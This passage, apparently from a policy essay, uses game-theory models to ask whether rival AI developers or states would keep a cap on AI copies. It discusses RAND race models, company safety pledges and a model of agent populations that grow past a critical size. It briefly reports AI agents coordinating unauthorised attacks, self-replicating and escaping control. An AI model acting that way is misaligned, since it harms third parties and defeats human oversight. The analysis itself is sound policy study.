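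Farming resembles a breach of a copy cap in the most important way, because a group could gain by having more members even though each member lived worse. But the case of a copy cap is more worrying. A band that refused to farm avoided the poor diet, at least until farmers came for its land. An actor that keeps a copy cap is still harmed by the selection that its rival's breach causes, so it has less reason to hold out than the hunter-gatherers had. On the other hand, two AI companies can easily meet to negotiate, whereas hunter-gatherers had no way to make an agreement across a continent.

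### Rivals whose numbers do not matter

Larger populations did not win everywhere. Some hunter-gatherers on remote islands kept their way of life because farmers could not yet reach them by sea. Assadi's suggested example is the Andamanese of the Indian Ocean, some of whom still live much as their ancestors did. The number of mainland farmers made no difference to them, so m was effectively zero. Assadi calls this a strong defensive advantage, one of three conditions under which he thinks humanity could escape being shaped by competition. The others are a world government and strong coordination between many actors.

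Weapons can protect a weaker country as an ocean does. Assadi observes that North Korea has about a twentieth of South Korea's output but far more than a twentieth of its political influence, because it has nuclear weapons and could shell Seoul. Suppose, for illustration, that North Korea gets a fifth of what the two countries contend over. South Korea then gets four times as much with 20 times the output, so 20^m = 4 and m is about 0.46. If extra AI copies gave a nuclear power's rivals no more advantage than that, doubling the copies would be worth little to them.

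Deterrence of this kind assumes that attackers mind their losses. Shulman imagines a war between two powers, one made up of self-concerned individuals and the other of superorganisms. Either could destroy the other by striking first, but retaliation would kill 90 per cent of the attacker's inhabitants. Self-concerned individuals would each face a 90 per cent chance of death. A superorganism could treat the losses as ordinary deletion and replace its lost members as it built new hardware with the spoils of war. The scenario is remote, but it shows that the copying that makes numbers useful could also remove the deterrence that now protects weaker states from stronger ones.

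Today's governments often accept a competitive disadvantage without disaster. Assadi's example is nuclear power, which many countries restrict more heavily than fossil fuels although it is generally safer. He doubts this freedom will last. Technology has been changing so fast that competition has had little time to weed out practices that put a country at a disadvantage, but this may change if technology develops more slowly. He also thinks it unclear whether future technology will favour defence. If one nuclear-armed state learned to block missiles and the others did not, it might conquer the world without first becoming richer.

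A state can try to make itself harder to overtake. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, argue that the United States should put avoiding strategic disaster ahead of winning the race to advanced AI, partly by making its AI systems more resilient and by preparing to counter adversaries' AI-enabled weapons. In the model, this lowers b for the state that prepares and a for its rival, because a lead over a well-defended opponent is worth less. The effect on a matters more because temptation separates a prisoner's dilemma from an assurance game. Firms have no obvious equivalent of the oceans and missiles that protect states, and their customers can leave for a cheaper service, so a cap between firms probably faces a higher m than a cap between nuclear-armed states.

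### Punishment without a world government

A cap may hold even though no authority can force states to obey it. In the contest example at m = 3, a lone breach brings 6.7 and costs 5, so any penalty above 1.7, about a seventh of the prize, would remove the temptation and leave an assurance game.

Assadi describes several ways to penalise defection without a government. The International Atomic Energy Agency helps countries build civilian nuclear power and withholds that help from those it finds pursuing weapons. Jon Hovi and colleagues proposed that parties to environmental treaties pay large deposits in advance, which they would lose if they broke the terms. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences, divided the fishing ground into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along one spot a day. They monitored and enforced the system themselves. The fisher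 whose turn it was would presumably have noticed anyone in the wrong spot, but nobody would notice an extra AI copy in a distant data centre this way.

Shulman thought superorganisms might solve the problem they create. Two states that distrust each other could set up joint inspection teams of copies from each side's ruling group. Each inspector could raise the alarm independently, their messages would be short and public, and both sides would regularly reset the inspectors to a saved version so that they carried away no secrets. This would require minds whose loyalties both sides could verify, and a treaty that permitted a great many inspectors.

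### RAND's model of a race

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), describes two countries trying to build AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Each country chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. Exactly one country gets there first and receives a payoff of A, while the other receives B.

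If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is less than a half. And if either accelerates, both pay a cost c, which stands for dangers such as misuse, loss of control and war between great powers. Accelerating alone therefore gains a country (0.5 − x)(A − B) and costs it c. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if

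(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

If c is larger, it is still an equilibrium for both countries to accelerate, but it is also an equilibrium for both to stay at the baseline. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game, and it is also known as the assurance game. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence is this kind of game.

For example, suppose A = 100, B = 40, x = 0.2 and c = 12. A country that accelerates alone gains 0.3 × 60 = 18, which is more than 12, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If B rises to 70, perhaps because the winner shares the technology with the country that comes second, the gain falls to 9, which is less than 12, and mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium.

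The RAND model is the small model of a cap with g = 0, a = b = (0.5 − x)(A − B), and wH1 = wH2 = c. The temptation test is then RAND's condition. Deadlock cannot occur because both countries accelerating is never good for them in itself. One accelerating country causes the whole cost, so restraint by the other prevents no harm and the fear test always holds. That is why Abraham and colleagues find that a country in any of their games will want to accelerate if it believes that its rival will.

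They list many ways the result could change. The country that comes second may do better than the first by learning from its efforts. Hasty development might cause small accidents and a public backlash that slows the leader. One country might gain more from winning, or be better able to push the risks onto others, and the two might disagree about how large the risks are. If a second country joining the race added to the danger, restraint would regain some value even after a rival had started to race.

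*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a starker result with a model in which players decide when to act as a race unfolds. The winner takes nearly everything, and a catastrophe harms all players equally. Because that harm enters every player's payoff identically, it drops out of the condition that determines when they act, and each races for the lead despite the risk of ruin. In the model of a cap, wH1 drops out of the fear test in the same way, but it stays in the temptation test because an actor that breaks a cap both have kept causes harm that would not otherwise have occurred.

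The same paper identifies private liability and prize-sharing as ways to weaken the incentive to be first. In the contest example at m = 3, if rivals agreed to split a little over a third of the prize equally and competed only for the rest, the value of a would fall below 3 and the prisoner's dilemma would end.

### Sabotage as another way to lead

A cap may also fail because one side can gain a lead without running extra copies. In a contest function only the ratio of copies matters, so halving a rival's copies is as good as doubling one's own. Attacking a rival's data centres also adds nothing to the selection cost, so the shared harm that might discourage expansion does not discourage an attack.

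Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND paper, first models the race between the United States and China as a single-shot prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is for each country to sabotage the other. He then adds "wonder weapons" that AGI might make possible, repeated play, and the option of a preemptive strike, and each addition makes the rivalry worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when he includes cumulative risks to everyone, such as misuse or AI systems with the wrong goals. Abraham and colleagues, by contrast, find that repeated play can sustain restraint if the interim returns favour it.

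The threat of sabotage can also deter a rival. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They argue that states would not make an aggressive bid to dominate AI because they would expect rivals to disable the project. In the model, the threat works like a penalty on a state that breaches the cap alone. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that the threat isn't credible because neither country could carry it out without using nuclear weapons. If so, sabotage is less tempting than Root's equilibrium implies, but it is also a weaker deterrent.

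### From building AGI to running copies

These race models concern a prize that somebody wins once, whereas copies earn money every day. Abraham and colleagues have a version of their model in which AGI may or may not arrive in each round, and the countries collect interim returns until it does. If both countries commit to a fixed pace, restraint is an equilibrium when

((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F,

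where p is the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round, C is the interim return to each country when both hold back, and F is the return to a country that accelerates alone. Interim returns can rescue restraint in a prisoner's dilemma, but only if C is larger than F. With copies it is almost certainly smaller, because a firm that breaks a cap alone earns more from the first day. The harm to that firm from selection comes later, if it comes at all.

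*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a situation closer to this one. Two firms earn profits continuously and can change their pace of development at any time. A firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's, but if both advance equally, both earn more. That shared growth corresponds to g, which the RAND model leaves out. A disaster ends both firms' profits, and it becomes more likely as the leading firm gets further ahead of a safety threshold that advances at a fixed rate. When the risk is low, only racing is an equilibrium. At intermediate risk, the firms may either race or hold back. At high risk, racing is no longer an equilibrium.

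Even this model differs from a cap on copies in one way that favours the cap. A firm in the model can pause but cannot give back the capability it already has, whereas a firm that has started too many copies can stop them. A rival with enough chips can also answer a breach by starting more copies of its own, so a lead in numbers may last only weeks. A firm cannot undo a rival's arrival at AGI that way. The value of a lead in copies therefore depends on whether the leading firm can turn it into a permanent advantage before its rival responds.

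AI research is the most obvious use for extra copies. Agents already do research and engineering inside AI companies, and if more agents mean faster progress, an actor that breaks a copy cap also speeds up its work on the next system. Suppose the chance of reaching AGI first follows the contest function. At m = 1, doubling the number of research copies raises an actor's chance from a half to two thirds, so a includes a sixth of the difference between A and B. If AGI is worth as much as its developers claim, that sixth could outweigh everything else on the left side of the temptation test. A cap that covered customer service but exempted research would leave out the copies that rivals have most reason to fear.

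## Assurance game: when a lone breach harms the one who commits it

A cap needs no punishment to enforce it if an actor would lose by breaking it alone. Suppose one actor's unlimited copies are enough to start harmful selection. The variants that multiply on its machines will also turn up among its own agents, customers and suppliers. If the harm to the actor outweighs the combined gains from extra output and its lead over its rival, it will keep the cap out of self-interest, as long as its rival does too.

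In the model, this means H1, the selection harm from a single breach, is large enough for the temptation test to fail. In the base example at w = 1, an actor gains 6 from a lone breach and loses 10. The fear test still holds there, so the rivals are in an assurance game.

### Whether one breach is enough

The premise has two parts, and the easier one to accept is that a developer cannot shield itself from its own systems. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) makes this point about the United States and China. A state that races may fall behind or provoke a war, as in past arms races, but it may also lose control of what it builds. A system that escaped control would threaten the state that built it as much as it would threaten that state's rivals.

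The model assumes that a lone breach harms both actors equally. In July 2026, however, agents run by OpenAI coordinated unauthorised attacks on other companies' systems, so a developer's agents may hurt others well before they hurt the developer. If the breaker in the base example bore only half of H1, its loss would fall to 5 while its gain stayed at 6, and it would again be tempted to break the cap.

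It is harder to tell whether a single breach is enough to start the process. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026), a theoretical paper from October, bears directly on this question. It models a population of agents that pursue goals their operators never intended and try to add to their own numbers. In each period some attempts succeed, and the population also loses agents, for instance because somebody shuts them down. The population grows if the chance of success is above a break-even level, which depends on how many agents each success adds and how many the population loses.

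If the agents work separately, each one's chance of success does not depend on how many there are, so a shrinking population can start to grow only if its agents become more capable. If they cooperate, their chance of success rises with their number, and there can be a critical size below which the population shrinks and above which it keeps growing, even though no individual agent is more capable. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who reported with a colleague in 1932 that goldfish survive longer in a group than alone. In one of Crawley and Tanaka's illustrations, a group of 16 agents has half the success rate it needs to sustain itself, and the critical size is about 463.

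If copies behave like this, the harm from a breach jumps at a critical size. A breach below that size does almost no harm of this kind, so an actor that trusts itself to stay below it expects a small H1 and is tempted to breach. A breach above it does nearly all the harm, and a second adds little, much as in the base example. Two firms' populations would count separately unless their agents worked together. If they did, two modest breaches could together exceed the critical size when neither would alone, and the second would then cause most of the harm.

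An actor that broke the cap would not know whether it had passed the critical size. That size falls as agents improve, so developers would have to estimate it again for every generation of models. Crawley and Tanaka point out that OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, while its published results for teams of agents on cybersecurity tasks stop at 16 agents. In the base example, an actor that sees a 50% chance of passing the critical size expects a harm of 5 instead of 10. This is less than its gain of 6, so it breaks the cap. Uncertainty about the critical size protects the cap only if the harm beyond it is well above 10.

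Crawley and Tanaka call their model a toy, and it does not show that any present population is near a threshold. It assumes that the population always loses the same fraction of its members and never runs short of resources. If larger populations are easier to notice and shut down, the critical size could be much higher, or there might be none. The model supports the claim that one actor's copies could start a process the actor cannot stop. It does not support the further claim that selection would then favour harmful traits, because it keeps the mix of agents fixed as the population grows. That claim still rests on arguments like Hendrycks's. If there is a critical size, a cap set above it would protect nobody, even if both actors kept to the cap.

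### How sure an actor has to be

Suppose that the premise holds and H1 is large. Two actors may then both sincerely want the cap and still both break it. Let q be the probability that an actor gives to its rival keeping the cap. In the base example at w = 1, an actor that keeps the cap gets 0 if the rival keeps it and −16 if the rival breaks it. An actor that breaks the cap gets −4 or −10. Its expected payoffs are

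keep: −16(1 − q)

break: −4q − 10(1 − q).

Keeping the cap is better if 4q > 6(1 − q), where q is the probability that the rival keeps it, which means q > 0.6. An actor loses 4 by breaking a cap that its rival keeps. If it keeps a cap that its rival breaks, it loses 6 more than if it had broken the cap too. An actor that is 55 per cent sure its rival will keep the cap will therefore break it, although it would much prefer that both kept it.

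The rival makes the same calculation, so each actor needs to be 60 per cent sure that the other will keep to the cap. Each also knows that the other will abandon the cap if its confidence drops below that. A rumour about a new data centre could be enough to end the cap, even if the rumour is false and neither side has changed its mind about the dangers of selection.

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten gave this problem its standard vocabulary in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988). An equilibrium is payoff dominant if every player prefers it to the other equilibria. It is risk dominant if it is, roughly, the safer choice for players who don't know what the others will do. In a game with two players and two choices, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the losses each player would take if they alone switched. The product is 4 × 4 = 16 when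 both keep the cap and 6 × 6 = 36 when both break it, so breaking the cap is risk dominant.

If two identical actors each think the other is equally likely to keep or break the cap, each gets −8 on average by keeping it and −7 by breaking it, so breaking is risk-dominant. Harsanyi and Selten thought that rational players should choose the payoff-dominant equilibrium when payoff dominance and risk dominance conflict, though Harsanyi later came to prefer risk dominance. For a cap between rivals with a history of mutual suspicion, his later view seems the better guide.

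The general condition for keeping the cap is

q > f / (f + t),

where f = g + b − w(H2 − H1) is the margin by which the fear test holds, and t = wH1 − g − a is the margin by which the temptation test fails. The loss from falling behind, b, appears in f but not in t. An actor that considers breaking a cap its rival is keeping runs no risk of being left behind, so b cannot tempt it. But b does determine how much it suffers if its trust turns out to be misplaced. In the base example f happens to equal b, and t is 4, so the required confidence is b / (b + 4).

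| b | Confidence needed | Game |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | Assurance |
| 6 | 60% | Assurance |
| 16 | 80% | Assurance |
| 36 | 90% | Assurance |

People who argue for racing often stress how terrible it would be to lose. The severity of that loss cannot turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, but it can make the cap nearly useless by raising the confidence each side needs before it will comply. Few rivals will ever be 90 per cent sure of each other. Measures that reduce the harm of falling behind, such as the resilience that Frelinger and Mueller recommend, therefore help a cap in an assurance game more than their effect on temptation suggests. The obvious alternative is to raise q by verifying what the rival does.

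### Races with the same structure

Several analyses of AI races reach the same structure. One simple calculation, which writers on AI risk have used to dispute the prisoner's dilemma, shows where the change comes. Suppose that an actor that builds superintelligence alone has a probability p of causing a catastrophe that ruins everyone. If it succeeds, it wins something worth W. A catastrophe is worth D, a negative number, and nothing happens if nobody builds. Building alone is then worth (1 − p)W − p|D|, which is below zero if

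p > W / (W + |D|).

If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the race stops being a prisoner's dilemma when p passes 10 per cent. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 per cent. Someone who thinks winning is as good as catastrophe is bad would be tempted to breach the cap until p reaches 50 per cent. How bad it is to lose the race does not affect the threshold, just as b does not appear in the temptation test.

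An agreement does not become practical as soon as p passes 10 per cent. Suppose that losing is as bad as winning is good, that two racers have an even chance of finishing first, and that only the first system matters. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as losing, a state that puts p at 12 per cent should hold back only if it is 81 per cent sure that its rival will. At 20 per cent, it needs to be 44 per cent sure. Mutual restraint becomes risk dominant only when p passes about 18 per cent. Between 10 and 18 per cent, both states would be better off with an agreement but would find it hard to trust each other to keep it.

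*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) starts from the view of people who favour racing and revises a payoff matrix in three steps to reach an assurance game.

| Step | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advocates' view | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Add catastrophic risks | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Doubt a decisive lead | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Add benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

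The first revision reflects dangers such as misaligned AI and preventive war, but it leaves the game a prisoner's dilemma. The second reflects doubts that a lead would last, because rivals can steal models or sabotage projects, and it makes racing alone no better than holding back together. Only the last step, which counts what the two sides could gain by cooperating, produces an assurance game.

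Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the catastrophic risks threaten a winner too, but in their matrix these risks lower the payoff only where both sides race. If the first step also lowered the lone racer's payoff by a point, that payoff would be 2 after the second step, compared with 3 for mutual restraint. The game would then be an assurance game even without a bonus from cooperation.

They warn readers to look only at the order of the numbers. The order determines which game it is, but not how much a government needs to trust its rival. With their final payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will too. If racing alone paid 4.9 instead of 3, the order would be the same, but the state would have to be about 91 per cent sure.

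Katzke and Futerman start from the premise used to justify racing, that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. If so, they argue, rivals have reason to attack the project before it finishes, and a state that lost control of such a system would face a threat to its own existence. Even a state that kept control would give the people in charge of the project enormous power over their own country. Each state should therefore prefer that nobody builds it. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and its rival gets 0.

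On those numbers, a state needs to be only 11 per cent sure that its rival will cooperate. Katzke and Futerman conclude that checks on compliance could be far from perfect and still allow cooperation. But they also describe a case in which being 80 per cent sure is not enough. The United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control, and that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build it, an outcome it considers as bad as losing control. So the United States builds. To hold back, it would need to be more than 90 per cent sure that China would do the same.

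The two examples differ in how badly a state does if it holds back alone. In the first, it does only slightly worse than it would in a race. In the second, it suffers the worst possible outcome, which fits the assumption of a decisive advantage much better. A wider gap between the good equilibrium and the bad one does not always lower the confidence needed, although Katzke and Futerman write that it does. In the base example of the cap, the gap is 10 whatever the value of b, but the confidence needed rises from a third to 90 per cent as b rises from 2 to 36.

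### Estimates and true risks

All these arguments assume that actors see the risks as the analyst does. In practice they choose based on their own estimates, and a danger they don't believe in won't deter them. Suppose that the true selection costs are 10 and 12, but both actors think they are 5 and 7. Each believes that breaking the cap alone would gain it 6 and cost it 5, so both break it. They expect to lose 5 each but actually lose 10. They have acted as if in a prisoner's dilemma, but their losses are those of an assurance game in which both break the cap. One such sceptic is enough to end the cap, because a rival that knows the true costs, and knows that the sceptic will break the cap, does better to break it too.

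There are good reasons to expect low estimates. Rendall and colleagues think that policymakers with no experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. They also note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so governments may disagree about who is ahead. Experts disagree as well. In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, only 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

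Estimates also depend on what rivals do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish actual from perceived incentives to race, and they are more confident that racing changes the perceived ones. A state that races may persuade its opponent that racing is necessary, or that mutual restraint is hopeless, and so create the rival it feared. The analyses above are therefore better read as a case to put to governments than as a forecast of what they will do.

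Better evidence could bring the estimates closer together, but it has been hard to get even inside one company. In its February post announcing a new version of its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) said it had expected capability thresholds to build agreement about risk across the industry, but often could not tell whether its models had crossed them. The models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, though the tests did not show that it was high. Nobody yet has tests this good for selection among copies.

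### What AI companies promised in 2026

The same policy shows how a company behaves when it cannot rely on its rivals. Earlier versions included a promise that did not depend on other companies. According to PC Gamer, Anthropic said it would pause training more powerful models if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. The February version dropped that promise. In its post, Anthropic blamed unclear evidence, a political climate hostile to regulation, and future safeguards that one company might be unable to build alone. Firstpost reports that it also cited "heightened competition".

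Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, attributes the change to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. This goes further than the fear test. The model assumes that a second breach does not reduce the harm, but Anthropic's argument implies that a careful developer makes the world safer by staying in the race, so that H2 is smaller than H1. If that is right, holding back alone helps nobody. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in believing this, because it profits from staying in the race.

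Anthropic replaced the pause with a conditional policy. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic drops binding AI safety pledge in revised policy* reports that Anthropic would consider a delay if it had strong evidence that every company developing highly capable models has robust safety measures, or if it had a "significant lead" over competitors. Otherwise, under the policy, it "will not necessarily delay". The blogger thezvi concluded in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company was basically giving up on hard commitments.

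The condition about a lead is the more informative of the two. A company far ahead has little to fear from slowing down, but a company driven by temptation would keep going to extend its lead. If Anthropic slowed down while well ahead, that would be good evidence that it had kept going until then out of fear rather than temptation. A promise to consider slowing down is much weaker evidence.

Later promises followed a similar pattern. According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter in July on the pace of development, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both endorsed. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that the signatories he had spoken to did not want a pause, but wanted to be able to slow down at some point with support from a third party. In September, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*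 proposed three steps: outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for others. The news agency ANI reported that Altman pledged OpenAI would match that step.

OpenAI's quick reply seems to fit an assurance game, in which a player matches its rival's restraint. But embedded evaluators slow a company down very little, so matching that step sacrifices almost none of g or a. The second step is a harder test because both companies would have to give up some speed.

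A promise to stop if others stop reveals less about an actor's preferences than it seems to. An actor in an assurance game can make it sincerely. An actor in a prisoner's dilemma also has reason to make it, because it would like its rival to hold back and could then break its word. Even an actor in deadlock, which wants no limit, can safely make the promise and gain goodwill if it expects the others never to stop. The promise does rule out an unconditional commitment, which is what Anthropic gave up.

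Such promises also don't settle which equilibrium the parties reach. If two companies each promise to stop once the other does, both keep their word whether they both stop or neither does. Katzke and Futerman argue that a credible conditional commitment by one side would be enough to bring in the other, since the second side would then be choosing between mutual restraint and a mutual race. They doubt, though, that any realistic commitment between states could change the payoffs when survival is at stake. The stakes are lower between companies, but Anthropic's condition covers every developer of highly capable models, so a single holdout would leave it unmet.

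None of these commitments concerns the number of copies, so a company could honour them all while running ten times as many agents. The nearest thing to a copy cap is what Crawley and Tanaka call population pacing, in which developers would raise the number of agents gradually in controlled settings, measure how the agents' joint abilities grow, and keep deployments below the estimated critical size. A developer could adopt this without trusting anyone, because the limit would protect it from its own agents. But if rivals ignored the limit and pulled ahead, the developer would have the same reason to abandon it that Anthropic gave for abandoning its pause.

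## Chicken: when the second breach does most of the harm

A cap becomes a game of chicken when both actors can live with the harm from one actor's extra copies, but the combined harm from both actors' extra copies would be ruinous. In the model, this requires H1 to be small enough that the temptation test holds (wH1 < g + a) and H2 − H1 to be large enough that the fear test fails (w(H2 − H1) > g + b).

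If falling behind hurts an actor at least as much as getting ahead helps it, chicken requires the second breach to do more harm than the first. This is because w(H2 − H1) must exceed g + b, g + b is at least g + a, and g + a must exceed wH1. Total harm must therefore more than double when both actors expand, so harm that grows in proportion to the number of extra copies never produces chicken between equal actors.

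### Why two breaches might be so much worse than one

Selection could work this way if the two actors' agents cooperate and only their combined population passes the critical size that Crawley and Tanaka modelled.

Competition for hardware and energy could also make the second breach do most of the harm. One actor might find enough spare chips and electricity to double its copies. Two actors doing so at the same time would bid against each other, and both would pay more for fewer copies than they had planned. This loss is immediate, so the weight w does not shrink it. If H1 = 4, H2 = 14 and w = 0.5, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, but an immediate loss of more than 3 to each actor when both expand would turn it into chicken. But a shortage also limits the damage, because actors that cannot get chips cannot start many copies.

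Wages might fall in the same uneven way. A single uncapped firm could keep its price just below its capped rival's, while two uncapped firms might undercut each other until the price of work barely covered the cost of the machines. But a firm that can expand a hundredfold may be able to flood the labour market by itself, in which case the first breach does most of the harm.

War is the most serious possibility. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to raise the chance that a crisis in the Taiwan Strait leads to war, and Taiwan is central to AI chip production. Two expanding states would want the same chips at the same time. But a lone breach could also start a war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, recall that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union to stop its rise, and that the United States seriously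 considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. If a state that falls behind is the one likely to attack, the risk of war counts toward H1 as much as H2, and the game looks more like assurance.

Published models of AI races give chicken little support. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, only the winner's pace determines the risk of catastrophe. If two equal states both race, the risk is 15 per cent. If only one races, it wins about 82 per cent of the time under their low-uncertainty setting, so the risk is already about 12 per cent. A lone racer always wins at least half the time, so the second racer never adds more risk than the first. Their formulas rule out chicken between two equal states, however bad a catastrophe would be.

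*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* explains a similar result by comparing the race with a nuclear standoff. A nuclear power that refrains from striking lowers the chance of destruction, and the worse a nuclear war would be, the larger the gain from a first strike must be to justify it. In the paper's race to AGI, a player that waits makes nobody safer, because its rival goes ahead anyway, so H2 equals H1, as in the RAND model. The game is Chicken only if a player still gains from restraint after the other side has abandoned it.

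### Two lopsided outcomes and a gamble

In the example with H1 = 4, H2 = 14 and w = 1, an actor whose rival has broken the cap gets −10 by staying within it and −12 by breaking it too. In either of the two lopsided equilibria, one actor expands and gains 2, while the other keeps to the cap and loses 10. Together they lose 8, whereas they would lose nothing if both kept the cap, but the actor that expanded would give up its gain of 2 by going back.

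The actors are identical, so their payoffs give no clue to which of them will expand. Let r be the probability that the rival breaks the cap. An actor's expected payoffs are

break: 2(1 − r) − 12r

keep: −10r.

These are equal when r = 0.5. In the mixed equilibrium, each actor therefore breaks the cap half the time and has an expected loss of 5. Both keep the cap in a quarter of cases, both break it in another quarter, and one breaks it alone in the remaining half.

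In chicken, confidence that a rival will keep the cap encourages an actor to break it, whereas in the assurance game it encourages the actor to comply. An actor that is 80 per cent sure its rival will keep the cap should break it, because it will probably avoid the harm of a second breach. An actor that thinks its rival reckless should hold back. Actors therefore benefit from a reputation for recklessness, which makes reputation an awkward basis for a treaty.

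Making a double breach worse helps both sides. If H2 rises to 20, each actor breaks the cap only a fifth of the time in the mixed equilibrium, both break it in 4 per cent of cases, and the expected loss falls from 5 to 2. (The game remains chicken, so single breaches still happen about a third of the time.)

A mediator trusted by both sides could also reduce the danger. Suppose it chooses among three plans with equal probability: both actors keep the cap, only the first expands, or only the second does. It tells each actor only its own part. An actor told to keep the cap knows there is an even chance that its rival was told to expand, and at those odds breaking the cap is no better than obeying. An actor told to expand knows that its rival was told to keep the cap, so it expands. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium. Each actor loses about 2.7 on average, roughly half of what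 it loses by gambling. Two governments seem unlikely to accept this arrangement, but it shows how much of the loss comes from not knowing who will give way.

### Expanding first and for good

An actor can try to settle that question by making its own choice irreversible. Collins, in *Strategic moves and commitment*, gives the example of a driver who removes the steering wheel before the cars meet, so the other driver can only swerve or crash. Collins notes that this works only if the commitment is both observable and irreversible.

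The economist Thomas Schelling analysed the wartime version of this manoeuvre in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so an advancing enemy can no longer count on it to run. When both sides dread a collision, the advantage often goes to the side that arranges matters to its liking and leaves the other with the "last clear chance" to avoid it, a phrase Schelling borrowed from accident law. Xenophon, he notes, placed his Greeks with their backs to an impassable ravine when he wanted to deter an attack, but left the enemy a way out when he had to attack.

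Under a cap, the equivalent is to expand first, openly and irreversibly. The rival then gets −10 if it yields and −12 if it expands too, so it yields. The first mover gets 2, which is 12 more than it would have got by yielding, so each actor has reason to hurry. If both commit in the same week, both get −12 and neither can undo it. A firm that sees its rival preparing to expand would have to commit first or yield.

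Starting extra copies is a weak commitment. If the rival responds by starting its own, the first mover faces the same choice between −10 and −12, and it does better to shut its extra copies down. A rival that foresees this may expand and wait for the first mover to back down. Schelling wrote that commitments would be worthless if their makers could undo them by declaration, and an operator can undo a breach of a copy cap almost as easily. This makes it practical to forgive a breach, but it also makes it hard for an operator to gain anything by breaching.

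Data centres are harder to undo. Once a firm has paid for the building and the chips, an extra copy costs it little more than electricity, and if it borrowed the money, it needs the income to repay the loan. But an actor can leave a data centre half empty, or fill it with work that the cap allows. Building one also takes far longer than starting copies, so a rival has time to respond before the commitment is complete.

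Customers who depend on an actor's copies may be its strongest commitment not to retreat. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an economy that relies increasingly on AI systems until halting them would cut off people's livelihoods, and armed forces that cannot remove AI without leaving the country exposed. They present this as a way for people to lose control gradually, through decisions that each seem sensible. Such dependence also gives a rival reason to believe that the actor will not retreat. In the example, an actor that has already expanded would stay expanded after its rival followed if broken contracts and lost services would reduce its payoff from retreating by more than 2. However, the actor can then no longer scale back for its own sake if selection among its copies turns out worse than it expected.

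The party that wants to preserve the cap can also use commitment. If an actor is certain to match any breach, its rival would get −12 instead of 2 by breaking the cap, and so keeps it. But once a breach has happened, matching leaves the actor 2 worse off than yielding, and the rival knows this. Schelling describes how Norway dealt with a comparable doubt about its will to resist. A 1949 directive told officers to mobilise after an armed attack whether or not the government ordered it, and to treat any order to stop as false. A state could similarly write into law that its companies' limits end on the day inspectors report a breach abroad. A mistaken report would then start the expansion that both sides feared. If one actor had committed itself to expanding and the other to matching, they would reach the worst outcome although neither wanted it.

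### When the lead is too valuable to concede

The main objection to the chicken model is that few actors would yield. If a lead in copies is decisive, the actor left behind loses its market or its security, so b is large and that actor does better to match its rival, even if doing so greatly harms both. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma.

In the example, the switch happens when b reaches 8. When only b changes, the danger in the mixed equilibrium rises well before that.

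| b | Each breaks | Both break | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 6% | Chicken |
| 4 | 33% | 11% | Chicken |
| 6 | 50% | 25% | Chicken |
| 7 | 67% | 44% | Chicken |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | Prisoner's dilemma |

When both actors have more to lose by yielding, both yield less often. At b = 7 the game is still chicken, but almost half the time the actors crash, meaning both breach the cap.

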